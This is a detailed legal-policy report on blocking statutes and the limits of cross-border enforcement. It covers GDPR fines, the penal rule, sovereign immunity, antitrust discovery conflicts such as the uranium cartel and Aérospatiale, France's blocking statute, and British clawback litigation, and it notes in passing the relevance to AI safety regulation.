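# Blocking statutes and the limits of enforcing AI rules across borders

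## How rules are enforced across borders, and what blocking statutes do

A blocking statute is a law that forbids or prevents compliance with another country's law, or the enforcement of it. Governments have passed such laws when foreign courts demanded documents from their companies, when a foreign government expected those companies to obey its sanctions, and more recently when foreign regulators began to fine their websites. In this report, the regulating state is the country whose rule is at issue, and the term includes the European Union (EU). The home state is the country where the company is based and keeps most of its assets and staff. The same conflict can arise over AI safety, because a developer can train a model in one country and offer it to users in all the others.

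The regulating state can run into trouble long before any home state intervenes, as a small Dutch case shows. Locatefamily.com is a free website that lists people's addresses and phone numbers to help others trace lost relatives. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021) reports that the site listed about 700,000 Dutch people, and that dozens had complained that they had never registered and did not know how the site got their details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company outside the EU that offers services to people inside it to appoint a representative there, and Locatefamily had none. In December 2020 the Authority fined it €525,000, with a further €20,000 for every two weeks it delayed appointing one, up to €120,000.

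The firm replied that it had "no business relationships in the European Union", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Warning for UK businesses after Dutch GDPR fine*. The Authority never established where the firm was. Its web host suggested it was in Canada, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021), which already expressed doubt that the Dutch could make it pay. Locatefamily deleted most of the entries that the Authority raised on behalf of complainants, but nearly three years after the fine, the Authority was asking, through the board that unites the EU's privacy regulators, what legal means it had to collect the money. Kastlová (2024) answered in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, treating the firm as American and concluding that a US court would almost certainly not help.

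### Making a rule, judging a case, enforcing the result

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, meaning its authority over people and events, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to someone. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to a particular case, usually in court. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, for example by seizing money, searching an office or arresting a person.

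International law allows a state to regulate conduct, even abroad, if the state has a "genuine connection" to it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists the accepted kinds of connection: conduct on the state's territory, conduct abroad with substantial effects there, conduct by its nationals, harm to its nationals, threats to its security, and a few crimes, such as piracy, that any state may prohibit. Extraterritorial rules, which apply to conduct or companies outside the territory of the state that made them, are therefore common. The United States, for example, applies its antitrust law to foreign cartels that raise American prices and punishes its own companies for bribing officials abroad. Two states can both have a lawful claim to regulate the same act, and international law has no rule for ranking their claims. An influential American restatement of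 the law once said that states must weigh their interests against each other's, but its successor dropped this requirement because states did not behave as if they were bound by it.

Whether the GDPR stays within these limits is disputed. Kastlová thought its reach was sensible policy, since a company can now do harm in Europe from another continent. But the regulation applies to any firm that targets people in the EU, even if the effects there are not substantial, and she called its legitimacy in international law "controversial at best".

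Enforcement is much more limited. In the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. This rule covers investigations as well as seizures. Kastlová points out that a Dutch official may not inspect an office in Chicago even at the company's invitation, because the US government must consent. US criminal investigators abroad likewise need at least the host country's acquiescence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

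If Locatefamily had kept a bank account in Amsterdam, the Authority could have gone after the account under ordinary Dutch law. A regulating state needs the help of the courts in a company's home state only when the company has nothing within the regulating state's reach. Some legislators write rules for foreign companies even when they can't enforce them. The legal scholar Dan Svantesson calls this "bark jurisdiction", and concedes that unenforceable rules can still matter to companies that care about their reputation.

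### Why courts collect foreign damages but not foreign fines

Comity is the respect that courts give to foreign laws and judgments without being strictly bound to do so. The US Supreme Court, in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), placed it somewhere between "absolute obligation" and "mere courtesy". In practice, it allows someone who wins damages abroad to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. Once the court does so, the claimant can collect on it as on a local one. Most US states have adopted a uniform act under which courts presume that a foreign judgment should be recognised. Courts must refuse if the foreign courts were not impartial or had no authority over the defendant. They may refuse if, for example, the defendant had no notice of the case, the winner obtained the judgment by fraud, or the result offends the state's basic public policy.

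Fines fall outside this arrangement because of the penal rule, an old principle that courts do not collect another country's fines and penalties. Paul Hastings' *Judgment of a Foreign Criminal Court Held Not Penal* quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's statement of the rule: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The uniform act excludes taxes, fines and other penalties, and English courts go further by also refusing claims under a foreign state's "other public law". The usual justification is that a court should not act as a foreign government's agent or have to judge that government's public laws, since judging them might give more offence than refusing the claim outright.

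Since *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), American courts have decided whether a judgment is penal by asking whether its purpose is to punish a wrong against the public or to compensate an injured person. Whether the judgment came from a criminal court hardly matters. A New York appeal court was willing to treat a Czech criminal court's award of compensation to victims as an ordinary debt, while a court in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, refused in 2019 to recognise a Korean criminal conviction, as the American Law Institute reported. Whether the creditor is a government doesn't matter much either. In *Ryckman* (2001), an Arizona court enforced a bill of nearly $500,000 that a Canadian securities regulator had charged a man for the cost of investigating his fraud. The claim succeeded because the regulator had not imposed a fine.

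Fines do poorly under this test. French anti-racism groups sued the American company Yahoo over Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, and a French court ordered it to keep the listings from French users or pay a daily penalty. The French court never imposed the penalty, but in 2006 a US federal appeals court remarked that it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would collect one, because the money would go to the French state and compensate nobody. Kastlová reasoned the same way about GDPR fines and suggested that regulators might do better to send victims to court for their own damages, which American judges can enforce.

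A treaty could override the penal rule, but the Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that no treaty between EU countries and the United States covers fines of this kind. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, and the United States had signed but not ratified it when Kastlová wrote.

### Why the company cannot easily sue the regulator

A foreign government usually cannot be sued in another country's courts, a rule called sovereign immunity. So although the penal rule protects a company's money at home, the company usually cannot sue the foreign regulator there in return. Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, traces the American version of this immunity to an 1812 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let private claimants seize a French warship docked in Philadelphia. Byrne is an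 interested party because he represents 4chan, an American message board that Britain's communications regulator has fined, and campaigns to change the immunity rule.

Congress put the rule into statute in 1976, with exceptions. Two might help a fined company, but neither fits well. One covers commercial activity, and issuing a regulatory fine is not commercial because no private trader could do it. The other covers certain torts, or civil wrongs, committed in the United States. Allaire (2026) writes in *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* that this exception leaves out discretionary acts of government, such as enforcing a regulation. Courts also require the whole tort to take place in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that a Maryland man could not sue Ethiopia's government for infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had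 happened abroad. The European Commission has immunity under a separate law on international organisations.

### Five kinds of blocking

A home state that wants to resist a foreign rule can do five things, and one statute often does several of them.

A blocking statute can forbid disclosure. A French law, in its 1980 form, makes it a crime to hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings. The penalties are up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €18,000 for a person or €90,000 for a company, according to *How Savvy U.S. Courts Decide to Order Cross-Border Discovery* in the Fordham International Law Journal. American courts weigh such laws against their need for the evidence and routinely order the documents produced anyway.

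A blocking statute can forbid compliance with a foreign law, so that a company breaks the law at home by obeying the law abroad. China adopted rules of this sort in 2021 but did not use them for five years. In May 2026, its commerce ministry issued its first order, forbidding anyone in China to give effect to US sanctions against five Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Beijing says such foreign measures violate international law and harm China's sovereignty and its citizens' legitimate interests, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), a report on broader regulations issued that April.

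A country can bar its courts from recognizing or enforcing a class of foreign judgments. The US Congress did this in 2010 for foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free speech standards.

A blocking statute can allow clawback, which is a right to sue at home to recover money paid under a foreign judgment or measure. Britain created this right in 1980 in response to American antitrust damages. Clawback works only if the original claimant has assets in the home state.

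Finally, a blocking statute can allow a suit against the foreign regulator, which requires an exception to sovereign immunity. The federal GRANITE Act, a bill that Representative Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced on 27 August 2026, would do so for orders under foreign "censorship" laws. A company subject to such an order could ask a US court to declare it unenforceable, but could not ask for damages. A Wyoming bill of the same name provided for damages of at least $1 million per violation. It passed the state's lower house but stalled in the state Senate, and a state could not have overridden federal immunity law in any case.

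### The company's choice

Whether any of this changes what a company does depends on the consequences of obeying and of refusing. The following model, original to this report, compares the two.

Cost of obeying = C + b·B

Cost of refusing = f·F + x·X

A company that looks only at money obeys a foreign rule when C + bB is less than fF + xX. C is the cost of complying with the rule, B is the home state's penalty for complying, and b is the chance that the company will suffer that penalty. F is the foreign fine or damages award, and f is the chance that anyone actually collects it. X is the profit the company would lose through market exclusion, and x is the chance of that exclusion. Market exclusion means that the regulating state bars the company or its product by law, by blocking its website, or by having it removed from app stores or an exchange.

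| What the statute does | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids disclosure | raises b·B | handing over documents becomes an offence at home |
| Forbids compliance | raises b·B | obeying the foreign rule becomes an offence at home |
| Refuses recognition | lowers f | assets in the home state are out of the claimant's reach |
| Allows clawback | lowers F | the company recovers part of what it paid |
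| Allows a suit against the regulator | may lower f or F | the regulator may hold back, or damages may offset the fine |

The size of each change depends on the facts. The French penalty for a company is capped at €90,000, and prosecutions have been so rare that b is close to zero. China's b was also close to zero until its ministry issued an order. Refusing to recognize a foreign fine has little effect, because the penal rule already keeps f near zero for assets at home. Refusal matters more for private damages, which American courts would otherwise tend to enforce. Domestic law can also keep f low. Ireland's privacy regulator has levied €4.04 billion in fines since 2020 and received €20 million, according to Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid*, because Irish law forbids collection until the appeals are over.

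None of the five directly changes X. The regulating state carries out exclusion in its own territory, using its own enforcement powers, and a law passed in Washington or Beijing has no force there. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026), which favours the idea of such laws, acknowledges that a Wyoming shield law would not stop a foreign regulator from fining American platforms that operate abroad. A home state that wants to protect its companies' foreign sales has to press the other government by other means, such as the visa bans Washington imposed on a former EU commissioner and four other Europeans.

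Suppose, using invented figures in millions, that complying costs 20, that the fine is 100 with a 5% chance of collection, that refusing carries a 30% chance of exclusion from the foreign market, and that there is no penalty at home for obeying. If the foreign market is worth 400, refusing costs 5 + 120 = 125, so the company obeys. A law that refuses recognition reduces f, the chance of collection, to zero, but refusing still costs 120 and the company still obeys. If the home state forbade compliance instead, it would need an expected penalty, b·B, of more than 105 to reverse the decision. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 1,050. If the market is worth only 10, refusing costs 5 + 3 = 8, and the company refuses even without a blocking law. Locatefamily, a free site with no known European business, was probably in that position. Refusing recognition changes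 the outcome only when x·X, the expected loss from exclusion, lies between C − f·F and C, which here means between 15 and 20. For example, if the market is worth 60, refusing costs 23 before the law and 18 after it, so the company switches from obeying to refusing.

The model is crude. Nobody knows f or x in advance, and a company that refuses once may face a second, larger fine. Executives may fear arrest when they travel, and some owners will refuse on principle even if they lose money. Companies also have more than two options. Yahoo obeyed the French orders in part, and a company can leave the market voluntarily, which avoids C and most of the risk of a fine but makes the loss of X certain.

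## Laws that forbid handing over documents: the antitrust conflicts

Ontario passed the first modern blocking statute in 1947 to keep its companies' files out of an American antitrust investigation, and many later blocking statutes were also aimed at such investigations. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies to fix prices or divide markets among themselves. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, an appeals court held that the act covers even agreements that foreigners make abroad, if they intend to affect American commerce and do affect it. Without that rule, producers could lawfully fix American prices by meeting in another country. A law review note, *Rio Tinto-Zinc Corporation v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1978), pointed out that the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, was also applying its competition rules to restraints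 on competition that began abroad.

Proof of a cartel is usually in its members' files, and American law gives claimants an unusually strong way to get them. Under the US discovery procedure, parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, including anything that could lead to admissible evidence. Courts in continental Europe allow far less, and gathering evidence there is a judge's task. *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (Sant, 2015) compares the European reaction to American lawyers gathering evidence there themselves with the likely American reaction to foreign police working in the United States.

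Baker (1978), in *Antitrust Conflicts between Friends*, traced the quarrel with Canada to different attitudes to power. Baker had run the US Justice Department's antitrust division until the previous year. Americans, Baker argued, distrusted both big companies and official secrecy, and the Supreme Court had recently made President Nixon surrender confidential papers. Canadians were more willing to let their government supervise large companies and keep secrets. A Canadian minister could stop a court from even looking at a document by certifying that its release would harm international relations. Foreigners owned 58% of Canada's manufacturing assets in 1967 and almost 63% of its mining assets, and Canada wanted these businesses to behave like Canadian companies.

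### The early laws and the Swiss bank records

Ontario passed its Business Records Protection Act in response to a US investigation of the paper industry. A grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, had ordered paper companies to produce records they kept in Canada. The Act forbade anyone to send business records out of the province in response to an order from an outside court or authority. Companies could still send records abroad in the ordinary course of business.

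British law allowed shipping lines to set their rates together in groups called conferences. When the US Federal Maritime Commission demanded the lines' papers, Parliament passed the Shipping Contracts and Commercial Documents Act 1964. The Act left more to ministers than Ontario's law did, since it forbade nothing until a minister decided that a foreign demand infringed British jurisdiction and ordered the company not to comply. France passed a law on shipping documents in 1968.

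By then the US Supreme Court had already dealt with such a conflict. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The trial judge ordered the company to produce records of its Swiss bank, which Swiss law forbade, and dismissed the suit when the company failed to produce them all. The Supreme Court accepted that the judge could issue the order but reversed the dismissal. The company had tried in good faith to comply, and the Court wrote, in a passage that Sant quotes, that "fear of criminal prosecution constitutes a weighty excuse for nonproduction". The judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records at trial. Since *Rogers*, US courts have been able to order a company to produce records despite a foreign secrecy law, though that law may protect the company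 from the harshest penalty if it fails to comply.

### The uranium cartel

The largest of these conflicts concerned uranium. The United States closed its market to imported uranium in the 1950s and 1960s, and according to the casebook chapter *Unsolvable Conflicts*, foreign producers divided up the remaining markets to survive. Prices had averaged about $11 a pound in the 1950s and then fallen far lower, according to an Australian inquiry quoted in *Time, Uranium and Legislative Process* (1978). The producers' cartel operated from about 1972 to 1975 with the support of several governments, including Canada's. After President Nixon lifted the import restrictions, the price quickly rose to several times its old American level.

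Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, had promised to supply electricity companies with uranium for years ahead at the old prices. It tried to get out of the contracts, and the electricity companies sued. In federal court in Richmond, Virginia, Westinghouse argued that the cartel had made the contracts commercially impracticable. In October 1976 it also filed an antitrust suit in Chicago against 29 uranium producers, seeking triple damages. It needed the cartel's papers for both cases, and most of them were abroad.

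In 1976, while the uranium litigation was under way, Canada issued regulations that barred anyone from releasing papers about the uranium export trade in the cartel years. Australia passed a law against producing such evidence the same year, and South African law also forbade it.

A US court ordered Rio Algom Corporation, which mined uranium in Utah and had its headquarters in Canada, to produce its records. The company asked the Canadian energy minister for permission on 23 June 1977. The minister refused on 19 July because disclosure would be "contrary to the policy of the Government of Canada in this matter", according to the court opinion published by Justia. The US judge then held the company in contempt and imposed sanctions, according to Quimbee's *In re Westinghouse Electric Corporation Uranium Contracts Litigation*. A federal appeals court reversed the contempt ruling that year.

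Westinghouse had also asked foreign courts for help. The Hague Evidence Convention, a 1970 treaty that the United States had proposed, lets a court in one country send a letter of request asking a court in another to collect evidence. On 1 December 1977, in *Rio Tinto Zinc Corporation v Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, the House of Lords unanimously refused such a request for evidence from Rio Tinto-Zinc, a London mining company.

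The Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused Westinghouse's request for four reasons. Britain, like nearly every other member of the Convention, had declared that it would not carry out requests for pre-trial discovery of documents, and this request was as broad as American discovery usually is. The witnesses also had a right not to incriminate themselves. The US Justice Department tried to remove that obstacle by granting immunity to seven Rio Tinto-Zinc executives, but it added that its own grand jury needed their evidence. That gave the judges a third reason, because the Convention covers only civil and commercial matters and the evidence would now serve a criminal investigation. Fourth, the Convention allows a state to reject a request that would prejudice its sovereignty, and the Lords held that this one would.

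Canadian courts took the same position. An Ontario court refused a request from Westinghouse in 1977, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused a similar one in *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gulf Canada Ltd* (1980) because the government's declared policy was to keep uranium documents secret.

The Chicago court was far less accommodating than the appeals court in the Rio Algom dispute. Yingling's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* recounts that ten of the companies had refused to produce documents because of foreign secrecy laws. On 7 November 1979 the Northern District of Illinois ordered them to produce the documents anyway (*In Re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*, 1979). The judge held that foreign secrecy laws had no bearing on whether to issue the order and would matter only later, when he had to choose a penalty for disobedience.

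In January 1979 the judge declared nine foreign producers liable by default because they had not come to court, and Westinghouse began to worry about their American assets. *Unsolvable Conflicts* reproduces the appeals court's account of what followed. The judge temporarily barred transfers of more than $10,000 out of the country. Within hours of hearing about the order, Rio Tinto-Zinc told its subsidiaries to move as much money as possible out of American bank accounts, and about $3.2 million went to Canada. Atlas Alloys, a subsidiary of one of the defaulting companies, wrote its parent 481 cheques for slightly less than $10,000 each, totalling $3.9 million. The judge then required court approval for transfers of any size.

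Australia, Britain, Canada and South Africa filed briefs asking the appeals court to consider the international consequences. In 1980 the court ruled that the judge could go ahead without weighing those consequences, and expressed shock that the governments had "subserviently" argued the absent companies' case. The same year Britain passed the broader blocking statute that created its clawback right. The companies settled with Westinghouse in 1981, before the court had set any damages against the defaulters.

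The secrecy laws kept many of the papers from Westinghouse, most reliably when it depended on British or Canadian judges to get them. They protected the companies much less in Chicago, where a judge could punish them for staying silent and freeze their assets.

### Aérospatiale and its five factors

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a case about a French-built light plane that crashed in Iowa. The plaintiffs wanted documents from the two manufacturers, both owned by the French government. The companies answered some requests, then insisted that any others go through the Hague Convention, because France's 1980 blocking statute allowed no other route.

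All nine justices agreed that the Convention could apply to evidence from the parties themselves, but five held that American judges need not use it, or even try it first. The majority called the French law "an extraordinary exercise of legislative jurisdiction" and thought the Convention often slow, expensive and uncertain. It also thought that letting foreign companies insist on the Convention would be unfair, because they could demand more evidence from American opponents than they had to give, and would gain an advantage over American competitors. The majority asked judges to show "special vigilance" against excessive demands on foreigners, but declined to lay down rules.

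Lower courts found some anyway. A footnote in the opinion listed five considerations from a draft restatement of American foreign relations law, and these became the usual test:

1. how important the documents are to the lawsuit;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether there is another way to get it;
5. whether withholding the documents would harm important American interests, or producing them would harm important interests of the country that holds them.

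Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, predicted that "pro-forum bias", a tendency to favour the court's own law and procedure, would "creep into the supposedly neutral balancing process", because few judges knew much about foreign legal systems and all of them used American discovery every day. He also argued that Congress and the president had already weighed American interests against foreign ones when they joined the Convention. He would have required judges to try the Convention first and turn to a case-by-case analysis only if it seemed futile or had failed. That would at least have shown them how well the treaty worked. He wrote that the majority had no evidence for its claim that the Convention was slow.

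Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* concludes that all of Blackmun's warnings came true. Lower courts kept repeating that the Convention was slow and expensive but never gained the experience needed to test that claim. According to the blog, district courts today never require a litigant to use the Convention to get evidence from an opposing party.

### Counting the decisions

Sant tried to measure the bias that Blackmun had predicted. He collected every decision he could find in which an American court applied the five factors to decide whether to order production that foreign law prohibited, and recorded which side the court thought each factor favored. He excluded decisions that used a three- or four-factor test or discussed fewer than four of the five factors, which left 56 cases up to 2014. When a judge called a factor neutral, Sant omitted that ruling from the factor's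 percentage.

| Factor | Decisions in which it favoured US discovery |
|---|---|
| Importance | 49 of 54 (91%) |
| Specificity | 52 of 56 (93%) |
| Origin in the United States | 6% |
| No adequate alternative | 46 of 54 (85%) |
| Balance of national interests | 42 of 52 (81%) |

Four of these factors call for judgment, and each favoured US discovery by at least four to one. For importance and specificity, the ratio was roughly ten to one or more. The origin of the information is a matter of fact, and it nearly always favoured the foreign law. Sant treats this factor as a kind of control group and takes the contrast as strong evidence of bias.

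The control is weaker than it looks. A foreign secrecy law usually covers documents that originated in that country, so these cases will nearly always involve foreign documents, even if the judge is fair. The other factors could also produce lopsided results if lawyers mostly take strong requests to court. Sant had litigated such a case himself, and more than half of the decisions he studied came from the federal circuit that includes New York. The table shows how judges scored the factors, not how often they ordered production.

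His readings of individual decisions make a better case. Many judges asked only whether documents were relevant, a much lower standard than importance. Others treated a request as specific because its wording was clear, and one court found a demand for hundreds of thousands of emails specific enough. In a 1991 case, the judge counted specificity in favour of discovery even though some requests were too broad, because the court could narrow them. The judge also found other sources inadequate because there were so many documents. On the fifth factor, courts often cited the American interest in "fully and fairly adjudicating" cases. Every lawsuit involves that interest, so it can outweigh any foreign law.

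Judges were just as generous on the question of alternatives. A bankruptcy court rejected the Convention partly because the procedure could take six weeks or more to get under way in France. According to *French Blocking Statute & Cross-Border Discovery* (Rouhette, 2016), the French justice ministry needs one or two weeks to check a request, and a court can then take up to three more to assign a judge. American discovery often takes much longer. The *Aérospatiale* appeal, which dealt only with whether to use the Convention, ran from an appeals ruling in January 1986 to a final decision in June 1987.

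Sant also reports that the number of decisions rose from two in the ten years after *Aérospatiale* to 50 in the ten years to 2014. He believes lawyers learned to force settlements by asking for documents that the other side could not lawfully produce. Some of the increase probably came from a change in the test courts used. Transnational Litigation Blog explains that lower courts at first used a different test and only later adopted the five factors, so a count of five-factor decisions would have grown even if the number of disputes had stayed the same. The count also leaves out demands from US regulators, which seldom reach a judge because companies think it too risky to fight them. No later count on this scale has replaced it.

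### The French statute

France widened its 1968 shipping law in July 1980. The new version punishes people who request or search for evidence for foreign proceedings, as well as those who hand it over. It makes an exception where a treaty such as the Hague Convention allows the exchange, so a company that answers a proper letter of request commits no offence. The law also binds people who want to provide evidence. In 2014 an appeals court in Nancy refused to make a French company give documents to its former American parent, which needed them to defend itself in a US lawsuit, and told the American company to use the Convention.

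Rouhette describes the law's purpose as giving French companies a "legal excuse" to resist American discovery. American judges began to treat the law as a tactic. One observed that French authorities do not in practice punish a company that raises the excuse, loses and then hands over the documents, according to a passage published on Mondaq.

The only known conviction came in 2007, in the Christopher X case. California's insurance department was suing a French insurer, MAAF, in Los Angeles over the purchase of a failed American insurer, Executive Life. A French lawyer working with the department's American attorney called a former MAAF director and claimed the board had approved the purchase in the hallway without debate. The Paris appeals court found that "he told a lie in order to get at the truth" and that he had sought evidence outside the Convention. It fined him €10,000, and France's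 highest court upheld the fine on 12 December 2007.

Rouhette, whose firm defends companies in such disputes, argued that the conviction made the threat of prosecution real. American courts disagreed, and *French Blocking Statute Still Unimpressive*, a post on Conflict of Laws, had already reached that conclusion in 2011. This was partly because the lawyer was collecting evidence on his own initiative and made the call without a court order. In a 2012 air cargo price-fixing case, a New York judge discounted the conviction and ordered Air France to produce documents, as Folkman reports in *Case of the Day*. The judge thought French legislators had meant to give their companies "tactical weapons and bargaining chips in foreign courts" and had never expected to punish them. France had also weakened its position by letting US prosecutors have the same information for a criminal case.

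After similar rulings in 2010, Mondaq (2010) suggested that companies give the American court specific evidence that they might face prosecution and ask their government to explain its interest to the court. A 2022 French reform makes it easier to get the government's position before the court. A company that receives a foreign request must now report it to an economic security office in the French economy ministry, which has a month to advise whether the law forbids disclosure. The company can show that opinion to the foreign judge. The reform did not change the penalties, and American judges can decide how much weight to give the opinion.

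### Whether enforcement would make a difference

In a 2018 California Law Review note, M. J. Hoda argued that US courts are more likely to order discovery when a blocking statute has a history of weak enforcement. A Fordham International Law Journal post summarising the note advises foreign governments to consider whether they would really prosecute violators. Some judges have reasoned similarly. In *Motorola v. Uzan* (2014), a New York judge ordered production despite the laws of France, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and wrote that a country that truly valued such a law "will prosecute its citizens for so complying". In a 2012 Florida case, bank officials faced one to five years in prison under the foreign law, but the judge disregarded it because it did not appear to be enforced.

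Heavier penalties under foreign law have also failed to stop a US court from demanding documents. In 2010 the fashion company Gucci wanted records from the Malaysian subsidiary of United Overseas Bank, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, to trace money belonging to sellers of counterfeit goods. Malaysian law punished disclosure with up to three years in prison and a fine of about $900,000, and the Malaysian regulator twice refused permission. The bank offered to cooperate in a Malaysian court case that would probably have released the records in two or three months, but Gucci's lawyers refused. The New York court fined the bank $10,000 a day, and a month later the bank paid Gucci $250,000 without handing over any records. At $10,000 a day, a French company would owe more than the French statute's maximum fine of €90,000 after about twelve days.

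Victims of terrorist attacks sued Arab Bank, a Jordanian bank, in New York, and both Jordan and Lebanon ordered it not to disclose customer records. When the bank obeyed, the US court penalised it by allowing the jury to hold the missing records against it. Jordan's prime minister complained to the US secretary of state. The US government told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had given "insufficient weight to the interests of foreign governments", but in 2014 the Court declined to hear the case. A jury found the bank liable that year, although an appeals court later threw out the verdict on other grounds.

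A history of enforcement cannot explain the disagreements among judges either. Sant describes three New York cases, decided within ten months of each other, in which companies sought records of counterfeiters' accounts at Chinese banks. The judges disagreed about whether American or Chinese interests should prevail, even though the Chinese law and much of the evidence were the same.

A credible threat of prosecution under a blocking statute seems to help a company more when a court is choosing a penalty than when it is deciding whether to order disclosure. The Swiss company in *Rogers* had its lawsuit reinstated, and Rio Algom avoided contempt after a minister refused its request for permission to hand over documents. But *Arab Bank* shows that a credible threat doesn't guarantee leniency. Weak enforcement gives judges a convenient reason to ignore a blocking statute, but there is little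 sign in these cases that they would respect it if prosecutions were common.

Prosecuting companies would also defeat much of the purpose of such laws. France wrote its statute to help French companies resist foreign demands. To convince an American judge that it takes the statute seriously, France would have to punish one of those companies for obeying a court order that the company could not avoid. Foreign regulators have usually been lenient with companies in that position, and American judges have then cited that as proof that the law does not matter. Some French legislators have proposed narrowing the statute because it does so little good.

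## Laws that take back foreign damages, and how the antitrust conflict was settled

Secrecy laws could keep documents from an American court but could not stop it from awarding damages. Under US antitrust law, a claimant who proves a loss receives three times that loss. *Antitrust Fall-Out* (Maher, 1982) reports that Australia's attorney-general argued in 1980 that the extra money was a punishment, because American writers themselves called such claimants "private Attorneys-General". Americans answered that tripling gives victims a reason to find and sue cartels that officials miss. Since the money goes to a private party, it was not obvious that the penal rule covered it. Britain settled the matter for its own courts in March 1980, while the uranium case was still running in Chicago.

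### The British act, section by section

Section 1 of the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* lets a minister name a foreign country's trade measures in an order if the minister thinks they apply to conduct outside that country's territory and threaten British trading interests. The minister can then forbid any business in Britain to comply with those measures.

Section 2 also lets a minister forbid the disclosure of documents if it would infringe British sovereignty or harm security or foreign relations. The minister may do the same if the foreign authority has not yet started proceedings, as with an American grand jury, or if it wants documents in general rather than particular ones, as in American discovery. Section 3 punishes disobedience with a fine, unlimited in the higher courts, but not with prison. Section 4 requires British judges to refuse a foreign court's request for evidence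 if a minister certifies that the request infringes British sovereignty.

All of this depends on a minister choosing to act. Sections 5 and 6 need no such decision.

Section 5 bars British courts from enforcing a foreign judgment that a court "arrived at by doubling, trebling or otherwise multiplying" the claimant's compensation. For 45 years it was unclear whether the claimant could still collect the compensation alone. In *Motorola Solutions, Inc & Anor v Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd & Ors*, Vos and Popplewell (2025) held that it could not. An Illinois court had awarded Motorola $135.8 million for stolen trade secrets and twice that amount as punishment. The Court of Appeal in London refused to enforce any of the award, including the interest, fees and costs, which could not be separated from the damages. The judges reasoned that if a claimant collected the compensation in Britain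 and the rest elsewhere, British courts would have helped it collect a penalty. They also thought a complete bar would discourage claimants from seeking multiple damages at all. Mitchell (2026), in *Enforceability of foreign judgments for punitive damages under English law*, questions why an English court should try to influence what people ask for in American courts. Motorola is American and Hytera is Chinese, but section 5 protects anyone with assets in Britain.

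Section 6 creates the clawback. A British citizen or company, or anyone doing business in Britain, who has paid under a multiple-damages judgment can sue the winner for the part beyond compensation. If L is the assessed loss, D the total award and P the amount paid so far, then

Amount recoverable = P × (D − L) / D

Suppose an American court finds that a British manufacturer overcharged a customer by $30 million and awards the customer $90 million. Because $60 million of the award exceeds the customer's loss, the manufacturer can recover two-thirds of whatever it pays. If it pays in full, it can recover $60 million, which leaves the customer with the $30 million it lost. If the customer has seized only $30 million, the manufacturer can still recover $20 million, which leaves the customer with $10 million, a third of its loss. The customer must collect the full $90 million to end up with $30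 million.

A company with its main place of business in the United States cannot use section 6, and neither can one sued over activities carried on entirely there. A British court can hear the claim even if the winner of the American case is not in Britain. Collecting the money is harder, since few countries would enforce such a judgment. Section 7 lets Britain make reciprocal arrangements with countries that have clawback laws.

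### A clawback suit that succeeded

Clawback appears to have succeeded in court only once, in a dispute over software rather than a cartel. World Programming, a British company, built a product that runs programs written in the language of SAS Institute, an American software firm. The English courts found nothing unlawful in this, but in 2015 a North Carolina jury found that World Programming had obtained SAS's software by fraud and violated the state's unfair trade practices law. The jury set damages at $26.4 million, which state law tripled to $79.1 million.

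In December 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce any of SAS's American judgment and upheld World Programming's claim under section 6 for two-thirds of what SAS had already collected. SAS had collected $4.3 million by then, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow, and the two-thirds came to $2,867,922.67. SAS objected that it had not yet recovered even its actual loss, and it began labelling each payment as compensation. Cockerill (2019) ruled in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* that a creditor could not avoid the act this way. By then World Programming was claiming at least $1,668,653 more.

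The order had force because SAS had about 637 employees in Britain. The London court also told SAS to stop pursuing a collection order in California, and threatened fines and imprisonment. SAS collected $623,886 in the three months before that injunction and less than $40,000 in the two months after it.

The North Carolina judge responded with two orders, one declaring that money SAS collected in the United States was not subject to clawback and the other barring World Programming from licensing its software to new customers for use there until it had paid. A federal appeals court upheld both orders in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (Wilkinson, 2020). At the existing pace, SAS would have needed 36 years to collect the full judgment, and with clawback it would have been left with only its compensation after those 36 years. Wilkinson wrote, "People, and companies, respond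 to incentives." Two months later the English Court of Appeal granted World Programming an injunction against enforcement outside the United States, as the barristers' chambers Twenty Essex reported.

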